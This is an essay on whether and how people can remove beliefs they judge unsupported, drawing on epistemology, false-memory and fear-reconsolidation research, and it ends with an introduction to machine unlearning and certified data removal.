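If you ask yourself whether to believe that it is raining, you look out of the window rather than examine your own mind. Once you see rain, you have nothing left to decide. Philosophers call this feature of deliberation transparency. As Nishi Shah defined it in 2003, you settle whether to believe something by working out whether it is true, and you can't settle it in any other way.

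When Karen asks whether to believe that she is musical, she ends up asking whether she *is* musical. She still holds the belief she is trying to remove, so the answer that comes to mind is yes.

She could instead answer the question by going back over what she knows. She has bad grades in music and a report about someone else, so she should conclude that she probably isn't musical, or that she can't tell. But people nearly always retrieve an old answer rather than work out a new one because, as Harman argued, they couldn't remember the grounds for everything they believe, let alone recheck them. And someone like Sally, who has forgotten why she thinks broccoli is healthy, has little to go back over.

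Philosophers disagree about why deliberation is transparent. One popular explanation is that one should believe only what is true, and that people apply this norm whenever they ask what to believe. In *The transparent failure of norms*, Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof (2019) argue that the norm does not explain transparency. Noordhof had earlier argued that it does not explain why people can't believe at will either. One reason to doubt the explanation is that people often break norms they accept. If only a norm turned Karen's question into a question about her talent, she should sometimes be able to disregard it. Some philosophers think that people do disregard it, and that deliberation isn't always transparent. But this probably wouldn't help Karen, because she answers the question about her talent from memory.

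### Giving up what one takes to be true

Isaac Levi, who interpreted the AGM model's belief sets as commitments, found a difficulty that arises even for someone who never consults her memory. To have what he called a full belief is to treat something as settled, so that its being false is no longer a serious possibility. He holds in *Are Full Beliefs an Abstraction from Credal States?* (Levi, 1999) that an inquirer is committed to judging all her current full beliefs true.

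Suppose Karen fully believes that she is musical. As she sees it, suspending judgement would mean giving up a truth and getting nothing for it. She can't justify the change as a way to avoid error, because she is certain that the belief is true. Olsson explains in *Knowledge and Inquiry* that Levi followed the American pragmatist C. S. Peirce in holding that people need to justify changes to their beliefs, but not the beliefs they already have. Levi asks what would give Karen a reason to start doubting, whereas an evidentialist counts missing evidence against a belief.

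Levi thought that a person could have such a reason in two kinds of situation. The first is when she finds that she has accepted a contradiction. Karen, for example, fully believed that the scores were hers, and then she believed the testing office when it said they weren't. Contradictory beliefs imply everything, so she can't use them to work anything out and has to give something up. Levi came to regard this as a routine that she adopts in advance, because someone with inconsistent beliefs can't make a reasoned decision about them.

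She may also want to fairly consider an idea that her beliefs rule out. Suppose her teacher suggests that she has a poor ear, which would explain her bad grades very well. If she keeps treating her talent as settled, she rejects his idea before looking into it. She can justify opening the question because she might gain a better explanation. *Mild contraction* (Levi 2004) argues that people choosing which beliefs to give up should consider the value of the information they would lose.

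The contradiction alone does little to remove Karen's belief that she is musical. It concerns whose scores they were, and she resolves it by accepting that they were someone else's. That is consistent with her being musical, and she would lose information by giving up the belief. Without the teacher's suggestion, Levi's account doesn't obviously give her a reason to doubt her talent. An evidentialist would see this as a flaw in the account, but it shows how someone could accept a correction completely, reason carefully about it, and still have no reason of her own to give up the belief.

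Few people are certain, in Levi's sense, about a talent they read about in a report, so the difficulty is less serious than it looks. For Levi, probability judgements that fall short of full belief are neither true nor false, so revising one does not discard a truth. If Karen's credence was 0.9, she already took seriously the possibility that she wasn't musical, and she can lower her credence without giving up anything she regarded as settled. Levi thought this possibility could remain open even at a credence of 1. For example, if you toss a coin until it lands heads, the probability that you will eventually stop is 1, but it is still possible that you never will.

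Levi also distinguished what a person is committed to believing from how well she lives up to that commitment. Someone committed to believing that Bill is Joe's father should say so when asked, and should include Joe when she invites all of Bill's children to a party. She may fail to do these things because of poor memory, limited reasoning ability or emotional disturbance, and she is then obliged to take steps to do better. Likewise, Karen may have given up the commitment when she concluded that she had no grounds to think herself musical, but still been disposed to say yes to her friend and sign up for the course. By the counterfactual standard, she has erased the belief only when those dispositions have changed too.

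### Settling a question and managing one's mind

Hieronymi's account of why people can't believe at will comes closest to explaining Karen's trouble. Hieronymi distinguishes two kinds of control people have over their beliefs.

People exercise *evaluative* control when they change a belief by reconsidering what is true. Suppose someone thinks the drive to the airport takes 45 minutes, then learns that she will have to leave at rush hour and reconsiders. Her belief changes as she does so, without a further step, because settling how long the drive will take is the same thing as coming to believe the answer. Deciding to change your shoes is different because you still have to take off the old pair.

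People exercise *managerial* control over a belief when they take steps to change it, as they would with a car or a coffee cup. Suppose you can't sleep because you're worried about whether friends got home safely through a storm. You want to believe that they did, so you phone them. You call so that you can sleep, but you come to believe they are safe because they answer.

The two kinds of control respond to different kinds of reasons. Hieronymi calls a reason constitutive if the person takes it to bear on whether the belief is true, and extrinsic if she takes it to show only that the belief would be good to have. Suppose your life depends on testifying convincingly that the butler is innocent, and you are a terrible liar. You have an excellent extrinsic reason to believe he is innocent, but being persuaded by it only makes you believe that it would be useful to think so.

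In a later paper, *Believing at Will* (2009), Hieronymi points out that "whether to believe" can mean either "is it true?" or "should I bring it about that I believe it?" Answering the second, practical question gives you at most an intention to do something to your mind. If you carry it out, the belief is a product of what you did, as soup is a product of making soup. She thinks this is what happens in Credam, where people make themselves believe things unusually quickly.

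The same distinction applies to getting rid of a belief. When Karen judges that she ought not to think herself musical, she forms a belief about her belief, and perhaps an intention to give up the original one, but she may not have changed her mind about whether she is musical.

Unlike the wish for a good night's sleep, however, her reason does bear on whether the belief is true, because it is a lack of evidence. Hieronymi notes that a single fact can be a reason of both kinds. If today is Friday and your exam is next Wednesday, you have time to study, so you have a reason to think that you will do well. You also have a reason to *want* to think so, because worrying would spoil your weekend. A fact's effect on your beliefs depends on which question you apply it to. Karen could think, "The scores weren't mine, so for all I know I'm not musical," which reopens the question about her talent.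 Or she could think, "The scores weren't mine, so this is a belief that a sensible person wouldn't have," in which case she has criticised the belief but might go on holding it.

Hieronymi holds that you can't settle a question, such as whether it is raining, without believing your answer. Action is different, because you can decide to raise your arm and fail if it has suddenly gone numb. On this view, if Karen still believed the old answer about her talent, she wouldn't really have reopened the question.

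That seems too quick. Karen might sincerely reopen the question on Tuesday evening, with the facts in view, and then return to the old answer when her friend asks on Wednesday. Hieronymi also accepts that people can be divided at a single moment. Someone may have a belief that she finds implausible in her better moments, which Hieronymi calls "incoherent and unstable" but thinks sometimes happens. In a note to the later paper, she describes a Credamite who believes that the available reasons show something to be true but doesn't take them to settle the matter, and so doesn't believe it. Karen would be his opposite, since she thinks her reasons show nothing but still treats the matter as settled.

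### Epistemic akrasia

The Greek word *akrasia* is the traditional name for acting against one's own better judgement, as when someone has another drink after deciding that he shouldn't. Epistemic akrasia is the equivalent for belief. Hawthorne, Isaacs and Lasonen-Aarnio (2021), in *The Rationality of Epistemic Akrasia*, count a person as akratic if she believes something and also believes that rationality forbids her to believe it, as Karen does. They also count her as akratic if she doesn't believe something but thinks that rationality requires her to.

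Some philosophers deny that anyone can be in Karen's position. Jonathan Adler argued that nobody can hold a belief while fully aware that the evidence for it is inadequate. The usual argument is that belief differs from action in this respect. A drink can still tempt you after you have decided against it, because the desire survives the decision, but evidence doesn't tempt you once you see that it is worthless. On this view, Karen must either have lost sight of the mix-up for a moment or be mistaken about her own mind, and have only a wish or a vague feeling that she is musical.

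The argument would work if evidence were all that kept a belief going. But Karen's theory about laziness could keep her thinking she is musical even if the scores no longer persuade her. The firefighter students' explanations sustained their beliefs in the same way.

A more common view is that akratic beliefs are possible but always irrational. Its supporters point to how strange it would sound if Karen said, "I'm musical, but it's irrational for me to think so." Sophie Horowitz gave a further argument, which Hawthorne and colleagues discuss. A detective called Sam works through the night and correctly concludes that his evidence points to Lucy as the thief. His partner then reminds him that his late-night reasoning was sloppy nine times out of the last ten, so his evidence probably doesn't support Lucy's guilt. If Sam believes his partner but still thinks Lucy did it, he would have to conclude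 that his evidence is misleading and that he reached the truth by luck, which is an odd thing to think about a belief he bases on that evidence.

Horowitz allows exceptions, such as a case where darts can land only at the points of a grid. When a dart lands, you can rule out every point except the right one and its four nearest neighbours. Suppose it lands at (3,3) and the five points you are left with are equally likely. Horowitz uses "Ring" for the claim that the dart landed on one of the four neighbours of (3,3), so Ring has a probability of 4/5. But if the dart had landed on one of those neighbours, such as (3,2), you would have been left with that point and *its* four neighbours, and Ring would be true at only one of those five. So you should be 80 per cent confident that Ring is true, and also 80 per cent confident that your evidence makes it only 20 per cent likely. Horowitz thinks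 this is rational because the evidence about Ring is misleading in a predictable way. Among the points you can't rule out, it supports Ring only where Ring is false.

Hawthorne and colleagues argue that exceptions are much more common than this. In one of their examples, you are rightly 79 per cent confident that the Yankees will reach the World Series. You think a credence of 75 per cent is enough for belief, but the true threshold is 80. So you think you ought to believe they will get there, but without realising it, you don't. In another example, the sceptical philosopher Peter Unger convinces you that nobody can know anything and that rational belief requires knowledge. You conclude that all your beliefs are irrational, but you still have them, and many are rational.

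They also construct cases that avoid the feature Horowitz relied on. In one, a pointer on a dial of 100 points is at 10, and you can tell only that it is somewhere from 7 to 13. The claim that it is at 7, 8, 10, 12 or 13 is true, and your evidence supports it, giving it a probability of 5/7. But if the pointer were at 7, 8, 12 or 13, your evidence would give the claim a probability of only 3/7. You should therefore think it more likely than not, at 4/7, that the claim is true *and* that your evidence counts against it.

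They reply that such beliefs sound strange because asserting something is a stronger commitment than believing it. You can believe something, suspect that the belief is irrational, and keep it while you check. If you flatly assert that the belief is irrational, you present that question as settled, which puts much more pressure on you to drop the belief.

These cases are persuasive, but they don't show that Karen's belief is rational. An akratic whose belief is rational must be wrong to judge that rationality forbids it. Karen's judgement is true, because she has no support left for her belief about music, so that belief is irrational.

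Suppose Sally reads a persuasive philosopher who argues that nobody should believe anything once they have forgotten the evidence for it. If he convinces her, she will think that she ought to give up most of what she knows, including that broccoli is healthy. On the views of Burge, Harman and McGrath, her new theory would be mistaken and her old beliefs would be fine. She is lucky that judging that she should give up a belief doesn't automatically remove it, because otherwise a single bad argument could wipe out most of what she knows.

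### Reasons to think people have more control

Helton argues that every belief can be revised in response to strong enough evidence against it. The argument is that people are rationally required to revise a belief when they have such evidence, and that if a belief ought to be revised, it can be. This evidence includes undercutting defeaters. If you think you see a bison in the distance, a sign that your eyesight is badly malfunctioning counts against your belief, just as a reliable report that the area has no bison would. Losing some confidence in a belief counts as revising it, even if you don't give it up completely.

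Someone can have the capacity to revise a belief, in Helton's sense, and still cling to it stubbornly. She has the capacity if she would revise the belief in at least some situations in which her psychological mechanisms were the same. Strong emotion or inattention can "mask" this capacity, just as thick padding can keep a glass from breaking when dropped even though the glass is still fragile. If Karen badly wants to be a musician, she might hold on to her belief now and still be able to give it up in a calmer mood.

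The weak point in Helton's argument is the step from "ought" to "can". People can owe money that they are unable to repay, and a belief might likewise violate a rational requirement that its owner can't meet. Even if the argument works, it shows only that evidence can change Karen's belief. Helton leaves open how the change happens and allows that it may be involuntary and outside the person's awareness. So a belief could be revisable in her sense even if judging that it should go never had any effect.

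The philosopher Sarah Paul argues for a more voluntary kind of control, in which people who are tempted to abandon a belief can sustain it through self-control, partly by force of will. Karen needs the opposite, a way to give a belief up. But if people have some say over whether a question stays closed, they may also have some say over whether to open it. Karen can decide to sit down with her grades and think about her playing, even if she can't decide what she will conclude.

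Some philosophers also think that suspending judgement is something a person does, rather than a state that her evidence puts her in. A doctor asked for a diagnosis, for example, can decide to wait for the test results. If suspending judgement is an action like this, Karen could do it for the reason she already has. But Karen made her judgement when she read the report, while the doctor is putting off one she hasn't made yet. Karen can refuse to say or assume that she is musical, but at first that changes only her policy, or what Jonathan Cohen called acceptance. She would have suppressed the belief, though with practice her habits of thought might change too.

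### How much control people think they have

Non-philosophers' views on whether people can change their beliefs at will depend on whose beliefs they are considering. *People judge others to have more voluntary control over beliefs than they themselves do* (Cusimano and Goodwin, 2020) describes seven studies that asked people how far they could change their own beliefs and how far others could change theirs. The studies had more than 3,500 participants in total, according to Dolan (2020) on the psychology news site PsyPost. Participants thought, for example, that other people were more able than they were to change their minds about whether God exists or whether social media has been bad for dating. The difference remained when the other person held exactly the same belief, and when that person was a best friend or romantic partner.

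The participants also seemed to think about the two cases differently. They were more likely to mention the evidence for the belief when judging their own control, and more likely to fall back on general ideas such as "Anyone can choose to believe anything" when judging someone else's. Someone who looks at her own belief sees reasons why it is true, as transparency would predict, and feels that she has no choice, while an observer may not think about those reasons.

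The studies measured people's opinions about control, and people could be wrong about themselves, others or both. Cusimano told Dolan that other psychological evidence suggests people are closer to the truth when they feel they have little control, but that the field hasn't settled the question. If that is right, an adviser who tells Karen to stop thinking of herself as musical is probably asking for something harder than he realises. The studies don't show how much control people feel they have over a belief when, like Karen, they can find no evidence for it.

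Later experiments suggest that people see limits on what others can choose to believe. In *Psychological Freedom, Rationality, and the Naive Theory of Reasoning*, Cusimano, Zorrilla and colleagues report six experiments on what people think others can make themselves believe, want or do. Participants thought that a person can choose whether to start reasoning but can't override the result. They expected her to be able to form a belief against her evidence only if she could change how the evidence looked to her, such as by forgetting or suppressing part of it. This is close to Hieronymi's view that reasoning gives a person evaluative control, and that if she wants a different result, she has to manage what goes into it.

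### When the judgement does end the belief

People often give up unsupported beliefs without this trouble. Suppose you think the library closes at eight because of a notice on the door, and then you see that the notice is dated last year. You immediately stop believing that the library closes at eight and look up the opening hours.

In this case, you judge that the library might close earlier, and you may never think about your belief at all. You also remember that the notice was your only source, so you know straight away that you have no other evidence. You haven't used the closing time to explain anything, and you don't care much what it is. And you know how to find out the right answer, so leaving the question open is almost no trouble.

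Karen's situation differs in all of these ways. She is judging her belief, she has used it to explain her grades, she likes what it implies about her, and she has nothing to replace it with. The firefighter and warehouse experiments suggest that the explanations and the lack of a replacement matter most. But participants in the ball experiment had no explanations to defend and still changed their minds too little. People may therefore not work out all the consequences of a judgement, even when it is about the right question.

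Karen would therefore do better to think about music than about her belief. She could ask what she knows about her playing, then examine her theory about laziness and her plan for next year in the same way, because either could lead her back to the old belief. If she does this carefully and still finds herself thinking that she is musical, further reasoning about her talent can do little without new evidence.

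## Removing a belief by acting on its causes

If reasoning doesn't rid Karen of the belief that she is musical, she could try acting directly on whatever sustains it. Possible methods range from breaking a habit to killing brain cells. Most of the methods researchers have tested removed something other than a belief, such as a fear or the feeling of remembering an event.

### Changing habits

In the *Pensées*, published in 1670, the French mathematician and philosopher Blaise Pascal addressed people who accepted his argument that it is prudent to believe in God but couldn't believe. He told them to copy believers who had once been in the same position, by taking holy water, having masses said and behaving as if they believed. He expected belief to follow. Hieronymi would call this managerial control.

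Someone who wants to lose a belief could apply the advice in reverse. Karen could drop the music course, stop telling people about her talent and put her instrument away. At first she would lose only some habits. The belief might fade later, partly because she would no longer hear herself repeat it, and partly because people tend to forget what they never use. But she might change only her policy, in which case the belief would come back as soon as a friend mentioned music.

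Changing a habit also changes what evidence a person meets. A man who stops going to church hears fewer sermons and probably talks more with people who find religion implausible. If he has lost his faith a year later, their arguments may have contributed as much as the change of habit, and to that extent he changed his mind for a reason. If Karen gave up music, by contrast, she would lose the best evidence about whether she is any good at it.

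### Planted memories

Psychologists can plant a false belief about someone's childhood and then try to remove it. Oeberst, Wachendörfer and colleagues (2021) did this with students and their parents in *Rich false memories of autobiographical events can be reversed*. The study had 52 participants, according to the University of Portsmouth (2021), where one of the researchers works. Each participant heard about two real events from their childhood and two plausible invented ones, such as getting lost, running away or being in a car accident.

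Over three interviews, the researchers asked participants to recall all four events. With one group, the interviewers were friendly and said only that the parents had supplied the events. With the other, they also used guided imagery, praised any detail the person produced and urged them to try harder. By the third interview, the rate of false memories was 27 per cent in the first group and 56 per cent in the second.

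The researchers then tried to reverse the effect without saying that any event was invented. They reminded participants that an apparent memory can come from a photograph or a family story, and asked where each of their four memories came from. They also explained that repeated requests to remember something can create a false memory. False memories fell to about 15 and 25 per cent, roughly the rates after the first interview, while memories of the real events changed much less. A year later, after a full debriefing, the rate was 5 per cent.

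Participants mainly lost the sense of remembering the event, and many still believed it had happened. Greene, Ryan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unringing the bell* that about 60 per cent of the heavily pressed group still accepted the invented event after the reversal. The method was also only partly causal. The interviewers told people that such memories often come from other sources, which gave them a reason to doubt the memories (an undercutting defeater).

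In their own experiment, Greene and colleagues asked about belief and memory separately. They told 123 people a false story about getting lost in a shopping centre at the age of five. By the end of the second interview, 17 said they remembered it and another 64 believed it without remembering it. The interviewers then revealed that the research team had made the story up. Most people lost the belief immediately, but most of the memories lasted longer. Of the 118 people who answered the questions again, 13 still remembered getting lost, though only four of them still believed it had happened. Four others believed it without remembering it. Three days later, six of the 101 people who replied still reported a memory.

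The other nine had what psychologists call a nonbelieved memory. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget had one for much of his life. He had a vivid memory from early childhood of his nanny fighting off a man who was trying to kidnap him. She later admitted that she had invented the attack, and Piaget stopped believing it had happened, but he could still picture it.

Warnings about the sources of memory don't always work. In *Trained but still tricked*, Bücken, Riesthuis and colleagues (2025) asked 294 people which of a list of events had happened to them as children. A week later, the researchers told the participants that they had confirmed five of the events, although the participants had denied one of the five. Forty-four people then said they believed the false event had happened, and ten said they remembered it. Some participants were next trained to tell where a memory comes from, while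 the rest did an unrelated task. Afterwards, 20.4 per cent of the trained group and 22.3 per cent of the others held the false belief. The false memory was present in 5.1 per cent of the trained group and 2.9 per cent of the others, so the training made no clear difference to either. Perhaps it failed because the false information seemed to come from the participants' own earlier answers, which they had less reason to distrust than a family story.

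### Drugs for delusions

A delusion is a conviction that someone keeps despite overwhelming evidence against it, such as a man's belief that his neighbours are listening to him through the walls. Doctors treat delusions with antipsychotic drugs, which mostly work by blocking the brain's receptors for dopamine, a chemical messenger. In 2003 the psychiatrist Shitij Kapur proposed that a disturbed dopamine system makes ordinary events feel significant, and that patients form delusions to explain the feeling. A cough next door seems significant, so the man concludes that his neighbours are listening. On this account, the drug weakens the feeling of significance without providing any evidence about whether the neighbours are listening.

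Patients taking these drugs often say that they still hold the belief but it bothers them less. The man might still say that his neighbours are listening, but sleep through the night and stop taping over the sockets. He is less distressed and preoccupied by the belief, and less disposed to act on it. Kapur thought that patients then had to work through the belief itself, which takes longer, and that old delusions could regain their force if treatment stopped. If a delusion returns in this way, the drug was suppressing it. If the man instead reconsiders his belief once it feels less urgent, the drug has only made it possible for him to change his mind.

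### Drugs given with a reminder

Some researchers have tried to weaken a memory by giving a drug around the time a person recalls it. They think recalling a memory can make it temporarily unstable, so the brain has to store it again in a process called reconsolidation. A drug that interferes with reconsolidation might weaken the memory permanently.

*Beyond extinction* (Kindt, Soeter and Vervliet, 2009) tested this idea with propranolol, a drug that doctors prescribe for heart conditions. On the first day, participants looked at pictures of spiders and learned that an electric shock often followed one picture but never another. The researchers measured how strongly participants blinked at a sudden loud noise while looking at each picture, because fear makes this startle response stronger. They also asked participants how likely a shock was. On the second day, 20 people took propranolol and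 20 took a placebo, and all 40 then saw the shock picture once, without a shock. Another 20 took propranolol but didn't see the picture that day.

On the third day, people who had taken the placebo still blinked harder at the shock picture than at the safe one, but people who had taken propranolol and seen the reminder no longer did. A few unannounced shocks, which normally bring a fear back, did not restore the difference. Propranolol without the reminder did not have this effect.

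The drug did not change how likely people thought a shock was. They lost a bodily reaction but kept the belief that one picture signalled a shock, which is the opposite of what Karen would need. Kindt and colleagues also acknowledged that the fear memory might have been inaccessible rather than erased, and that no behavioural test could distinguish the two.

A woman whom Kindt treated after an attack in Johannesburg described a similar change. According to The New Republic's *The Cure For Fear*, she woke the next morning still able to picture the man's dirty cap and plastic shoes, but could think about the attack without panic. She had lost the fear but still remembered the attack and believed it had happened. One patient's report isn't enough to establish that the drug was responsible.

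Kindt's laboratory repeated the startle result several times, then began to have trouble reproducing it. Bos, Beckers and Kindt (2014), in *Noradrenergic Blockade of Memory Reconsolidation*, gave propranolol to 44 students before the reminder. Their blood pressure fell, so the drug was active, but their startle response was as strong as ever the next day. It didn't decline even when they saw the picture repeatedly without a shock, which usually reduces fear. Changing the instructions after the first 24 students made no difference, and the researchers could not explain the failure.

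Comparison with a placebo can also show that an apparent success has another explanation. In *Modification of Fear Memory by Pharmacological and Behavioural Interventions during Reconsolidation*, participants given propranolol reacted less to a shock picture they had seen again as a reminder than to one they had not. Comparison with the placebo group showed that this difference came from a stronger reaction to the other picture, not from reduced fear of the reminder.

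One explanation for the failures is that a memory becomes unstable only if the reminder contains a surprise, and that several surprises in a row end the chance to change it. *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation* (Stemerding, Stibbe and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 91 people, again in Kindt's laboratory. On the first day, a shock followed every second appearance of a coloured pattern. The next day, one appearance without a shock should therefore cause no surprise, two in a row should cause one, and four should cause several. Everyone then took propranolol. Only the group that had one surprise should have lost its fear, but the researchers found no sign that the drug had worked in that group. The other two groups didn't clearly keep their fear either, so the experiment couldn't settle whether the explanation is right.

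*Propranolol-induced inhibition of unconditioned stimulus-reactivated fear memory prevents the return of fear* reports a later positive result from three experiments with 127 volunteers, in which the shock itself served as the reminder. Propranolol reduced fear of every picture linked to the shock, and the effect lasted at least two weeks. But Chalkia, Weermeijer and colleagues (2019), in *Acute but Not Permanent Effects of Propranolol on Fear Memory Expression*, found only a temporary effect. They also note that animals that seem to have lost a memory after a more powerful drug can sometimes show it again if they get another dose before the test, because they still have the memory but express it only in the drugged state. Another method uses no drugs and gives a reminder shortly before a series of safe presentations, but *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning*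 found that only a minority of later studies reproduced its benefit.

Peters, Filmer and colleagues (2025), in *Re-encountering the phobic cue within days after a reconsolidation intervention is crucial*, came closer to testing beliefs. They had 69 people with a spider phobia stand with their hands near an open tank containing a tarantula, then gave them propranolol or a placebo. Two days later, people in both conditions had improved about equally. Over the following year, propranolol did better than the placebo among people who had faced spiders again two days after treatment, but those who took propranolol and waited four weeks to face them had no such advantage.

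Peters and colleagues suggest that facing a spider soon after treatment lets people replace a belief such as "I can't cope with spiders" with a better one. If so, the drug would change how people behave, and they would revise the belief because of what they saw themselves do. That would be an ordinary change of mind, based on evidence the drug helped to produce. But the placebo group also faced spiders after two days and did just as well at the time. They had much the same evidence about themselves, so it is unclear on this explanation why they benefited less in the long run.

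### Killing the cells that hold a memory

The most drastic method is to destroy the cells that store a memory. The psychologist Karl Lashley spent about 30 years cutting out different parts of rats' cortex, the brain's outer layer, to find where they store what they learn about mazes. The memory loss depended on how much he removed, not where he cut. *Continuing the search for the engram* (Josselyn, 2010) describes how Josselyn's laboratory had more success with a simpler memory in mice. The researchers played a tone and gave the mouse a mild shock to the feet. When they played the tone again later, the mouse froze.

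This fear depends on the lateral amygdala, a small region deep in the brain. Josselyn's group found that brain cells there compete to store the memory, and that cells with more of a protein called CREB tend to win. The group used a virus to raise CREB in a small share of the cells, which were then three times as likely as their neighbours to be active when the mouse learned or recalled the fear. The researchers could therefore influence in advance which cells would store the memory.

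They then added a gene to the virus that made the same cells vulnerable to diphtheria toxin, which normally doesn't harm mouse cells. After the mice had learned to fear the tone, an injection of the toxin killed those cells. In *Selective erasure of a fear memory* (2009), Jin-Hee Han and colleagues reported that the mice no longer showed the fear, whereas killing a similar number of randomly chosen cells in the same region did not remove it. According to National Geographic's *Erasing a memory reveals the neurons that encode it*, the fear had not returned after 12 days, and the mice could learn it again. Faster learning the second time would suggest that part of the memory had survived.

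Temporarily silencing the cells has a different result. In an experiment described in *The first two decades of CREB-memory research*, Yu Zhou and colleagues gave such cells a receptor that let the researchers silence them with a chemical. The mice showed less fear while the cells were silenced, but the fear returned in tests without the chemical. Susumu Tonegawa, a neuroscientist quoted in The Scientist's *Lost Memories Reactivated in Mice*, similarly said that memories that mice had apparently lost after taking a drug may be inaccessible rather than erased.

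Killing the cells removed a reaction to a tone, but it is unclear whether it removed a belief, even if a mouse's expectation of a shock counts as one. Kindt's participants could say that they still expected a shock after their startle response had gone. Mice that no longer freeze may still expect one too, but they can't report it. The researchers also had to prepare the cells before the mice learned anything, which nobody did for Karen before she read the report. Her belief also involves her grades, courses and plans, so it is unlikely to depend on a few cells in one region.

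### Losing a belief without a reason

Suppose a drug did remove Karen's belief. If someone asked why she no longer thought she was musical, she could truthfully answer, "Because I took a drug." That would explain the change but give nobody else a reason to doubt her talent. If she had dropped the belief because the scores weren't hers, her answer would also give other people a reason to doubt it.

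Removing a belief by acting on its cause is different from learning what caused it. The philosopher Richard Joyce imagined discovering that someone had once slipped you a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo. The discovery should make you doubt the belief until you can check it, because you would have had it whether or not he lost. Such a discovery is called an undercutting defeater, and you respond to it by reasoning. The pill's effect on your brain may be unchanged, so the belief may persist. If someone instead secretly gave you an antidote, you would lose a true belief without learning anything about Napoleon or the pill. Oeberst's participants learned about the possible causes of their memories, whereas Han and colleagues altered a cause directly.

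How a person loses a belief can matter even when the belief has no support. With or without the drug, Karen should end up with no firm opinion about her talent, since that is what her evidence supports. But the drug could give her that attitude without her holding it *because* of the evidence, just as a juror who tosses a coin may reach the correct verdict. The drug would have removed a well-supported belief just as effectively. Suppose the testing office later announced that the scores were hers after all. If Karen had given up the belief because of the mix-up, she would know at once to reconsider it. She might not if the drug had removed both the belief and her sense of what the scores had to do with music.

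Karen could still have a good reason to take the drug. She has already judged that nothing supports her belief, so she would be using the drug to act on that judgement, much as someone who has decided to get up early uses an alarm clock. Even Carr's principle that people should change their beliefs only by updating on evidence gives her little reason to refuse, because the drug would remove a belief that updating should already have removed. The objection is much stronger if she wants to remove a belief because it is unpleasant, or if somebody else chooses which belief to remove, since the choice may then have nothing to do with the evidence.

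### A pill that deletes one belief

If Karen took a pill that deleted only her belief that she is musical, she would have no opinion on the matter, but she would still think that her bad grades in music came from laziness. When a friend asked whether she was musical, she would reason that she would have done well if she had worked, so she probably is. Under Harman's Get Back Principle, she should not drop that belief alone, because she can easily infer it again from the beliefs she keeps.

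Credences make it clearer why the pill fails. Suppose Karen is 0.9 confident that she was lazy. She is 0.95 confident that she is musical if she was lazy, and 0.2 confident if she wasn't. Those figures already determine how confident she should be that she is musical:

Cr(musical) = Cr(musical given lazy) × Cr(lazy) + Cr(musical given not lazy) × Cr(not lazy)

= 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.875

If the pill deletes only her credence that she is musical, she can recalculate it from her remaining credences. To lower it to 0.5, its value before the report in the earlier example, the pill would also have to lower her credence that she was lazy to 0.4 or weaken the link she sees between laziness and talent.

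Suppose a stronger pill also deletes the belief about laziness and all memory of the report and the mix-up. Karen can't think why she has enrolled in a music course, and her phone is full of messages in which she tells friends about her talent. She reasonably supposes that she had grounds for saying so, which makes these traces of the deleted belief in her talent evidence for it. If about 80 per cent of her past opinions about her own abilities have proved right, and she has nothing else to go on, she should now be about 0.8 confident that she is musical.

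Piaget avoided this problem because he remembered that his nanny had confessed, so he could picture the kidnapping without believing in it. If Karen remembers the mix-up, she can likewise read her old messages without taking them seriously. Deleting the whole episode would therefore make her more likely to believe in her talent again than deleting only part of it and leaving her memory of the correction.

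The makers of the pill might try to delete everything that could lead her back to the belief. They would have to remove her memories of choosing the course and of talking to her friends about it, and each deletion would leave further gaps, such as an afternoon she can't account for. The deletions would also destroy many true memories, and her friends would still remember what she had told them. For a belief with more connections, such as the belief that Paris is in France, the losses would be enormous. The pill would work best on an isolated belief like Sally's about broccoli, which she can't trace to any source and from which she has probably inferred little else.

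Deletion also can't do much of what the counterfactual standard requires. The pill would have to reduce Karen's confidence in her scientific ability without removing it, and restore her good opinion of her history work. It would have to let her teacher's praise keep its full weight but give the rhythm exercise none. It would also have to change her habits, her plans, and how she would respond to the next news about her talent, while leaving her memory of the mix-up alone.

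To design this pill, someone would first have to work out what Karen would now think if she had never seen the report. They would need to know how the report had affected her other beliefs, because the answer isn't in the belief itself and wouldn't be in a perfect map of the brain cells that store it. Harman thought people do not keep a record of such effects. With one, Karen could work out for herself what she ought to think, although she might still need the pill to make her think it.

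## Removing learned content from a trained model

The developers of a trained model can train it again without the unwanted data, an option Karen lacks. Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, so computer scientists have looked for cheaper ways to get the same or a similar result. They call this machine unlearning.

### Why people want it

Research on unlearning began with concerns about privacy. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, lets people ask a company to delete their data, under what is often called the right to be forgotten. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, points out that deletion was practical when companies stored data in an orderly way. Google, for example, could remove links from its search index. But lawmakers did not have machine learning in mind, and a company that deletes someone's photographs may still be running a model trained on them.

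Copyright is another reason to remove learned content. Several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the alleged use of their articles, according to *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research up to August 2026. Developers also want to remove outdated facts, falsehoods and dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a weapon.

Liu divides these aims into returning data to its owner and correcting a model, which need different evidence. Someone who withdraws her photographs wants the company to stop benefiting from them, even if the model would recognise faces just as well without them. A developer who doesn't want a chatbot to explain how to make napalm cares about what the chatbot can do, regardless of which documents it learned from, and may be satisfied without a formal guarantee.

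### Exact, approximate and certified unlearning

Two training runs on the same data can produce different models, because the starting weights and the order of the data usually vary at random. Definitions of unlearning therefore compare probabilities. Unlearning is exact if it produces every possible model with the same probability as retraining without the deleted data, and approximate if the probabilities are only close. Many researchers also use "approximate" for methods that aim to make a model behave like a retrained one but come with no guarantee.

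Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, defined how close is close enough. They call a method ε-certified if, for every training set, every deleted example and every set T of possible models:

e^(−ε) ≤ P(unlearning gives a model in T) / P(retraining gives a model in T) ≤ e^ε

T could be, for instance, all the models that recognise your face in a particular photograph. If ε is 0, the ratio is always 1 and the unlearning is exact. If ε is 0.1, any outcome is at most about 10.5 per cent more likely, or 9.5 per cent less likely, after unlearning than after retraining. If an inspector starts out 50 per cent confident that a finished model once learned from your photograph, her confidence can't rise above about 52.5 per cent, however closely she examines the model. A looser version of the definition adds a second number, δ, which allows for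 a small probability that the limit fails.

This is a form of the counterfactual standard that people can prove things about. It applies to a method and the range of models the method could produce, so nobody can tell whether a single model meets it from its weights alone.

### A mean and a moving weight

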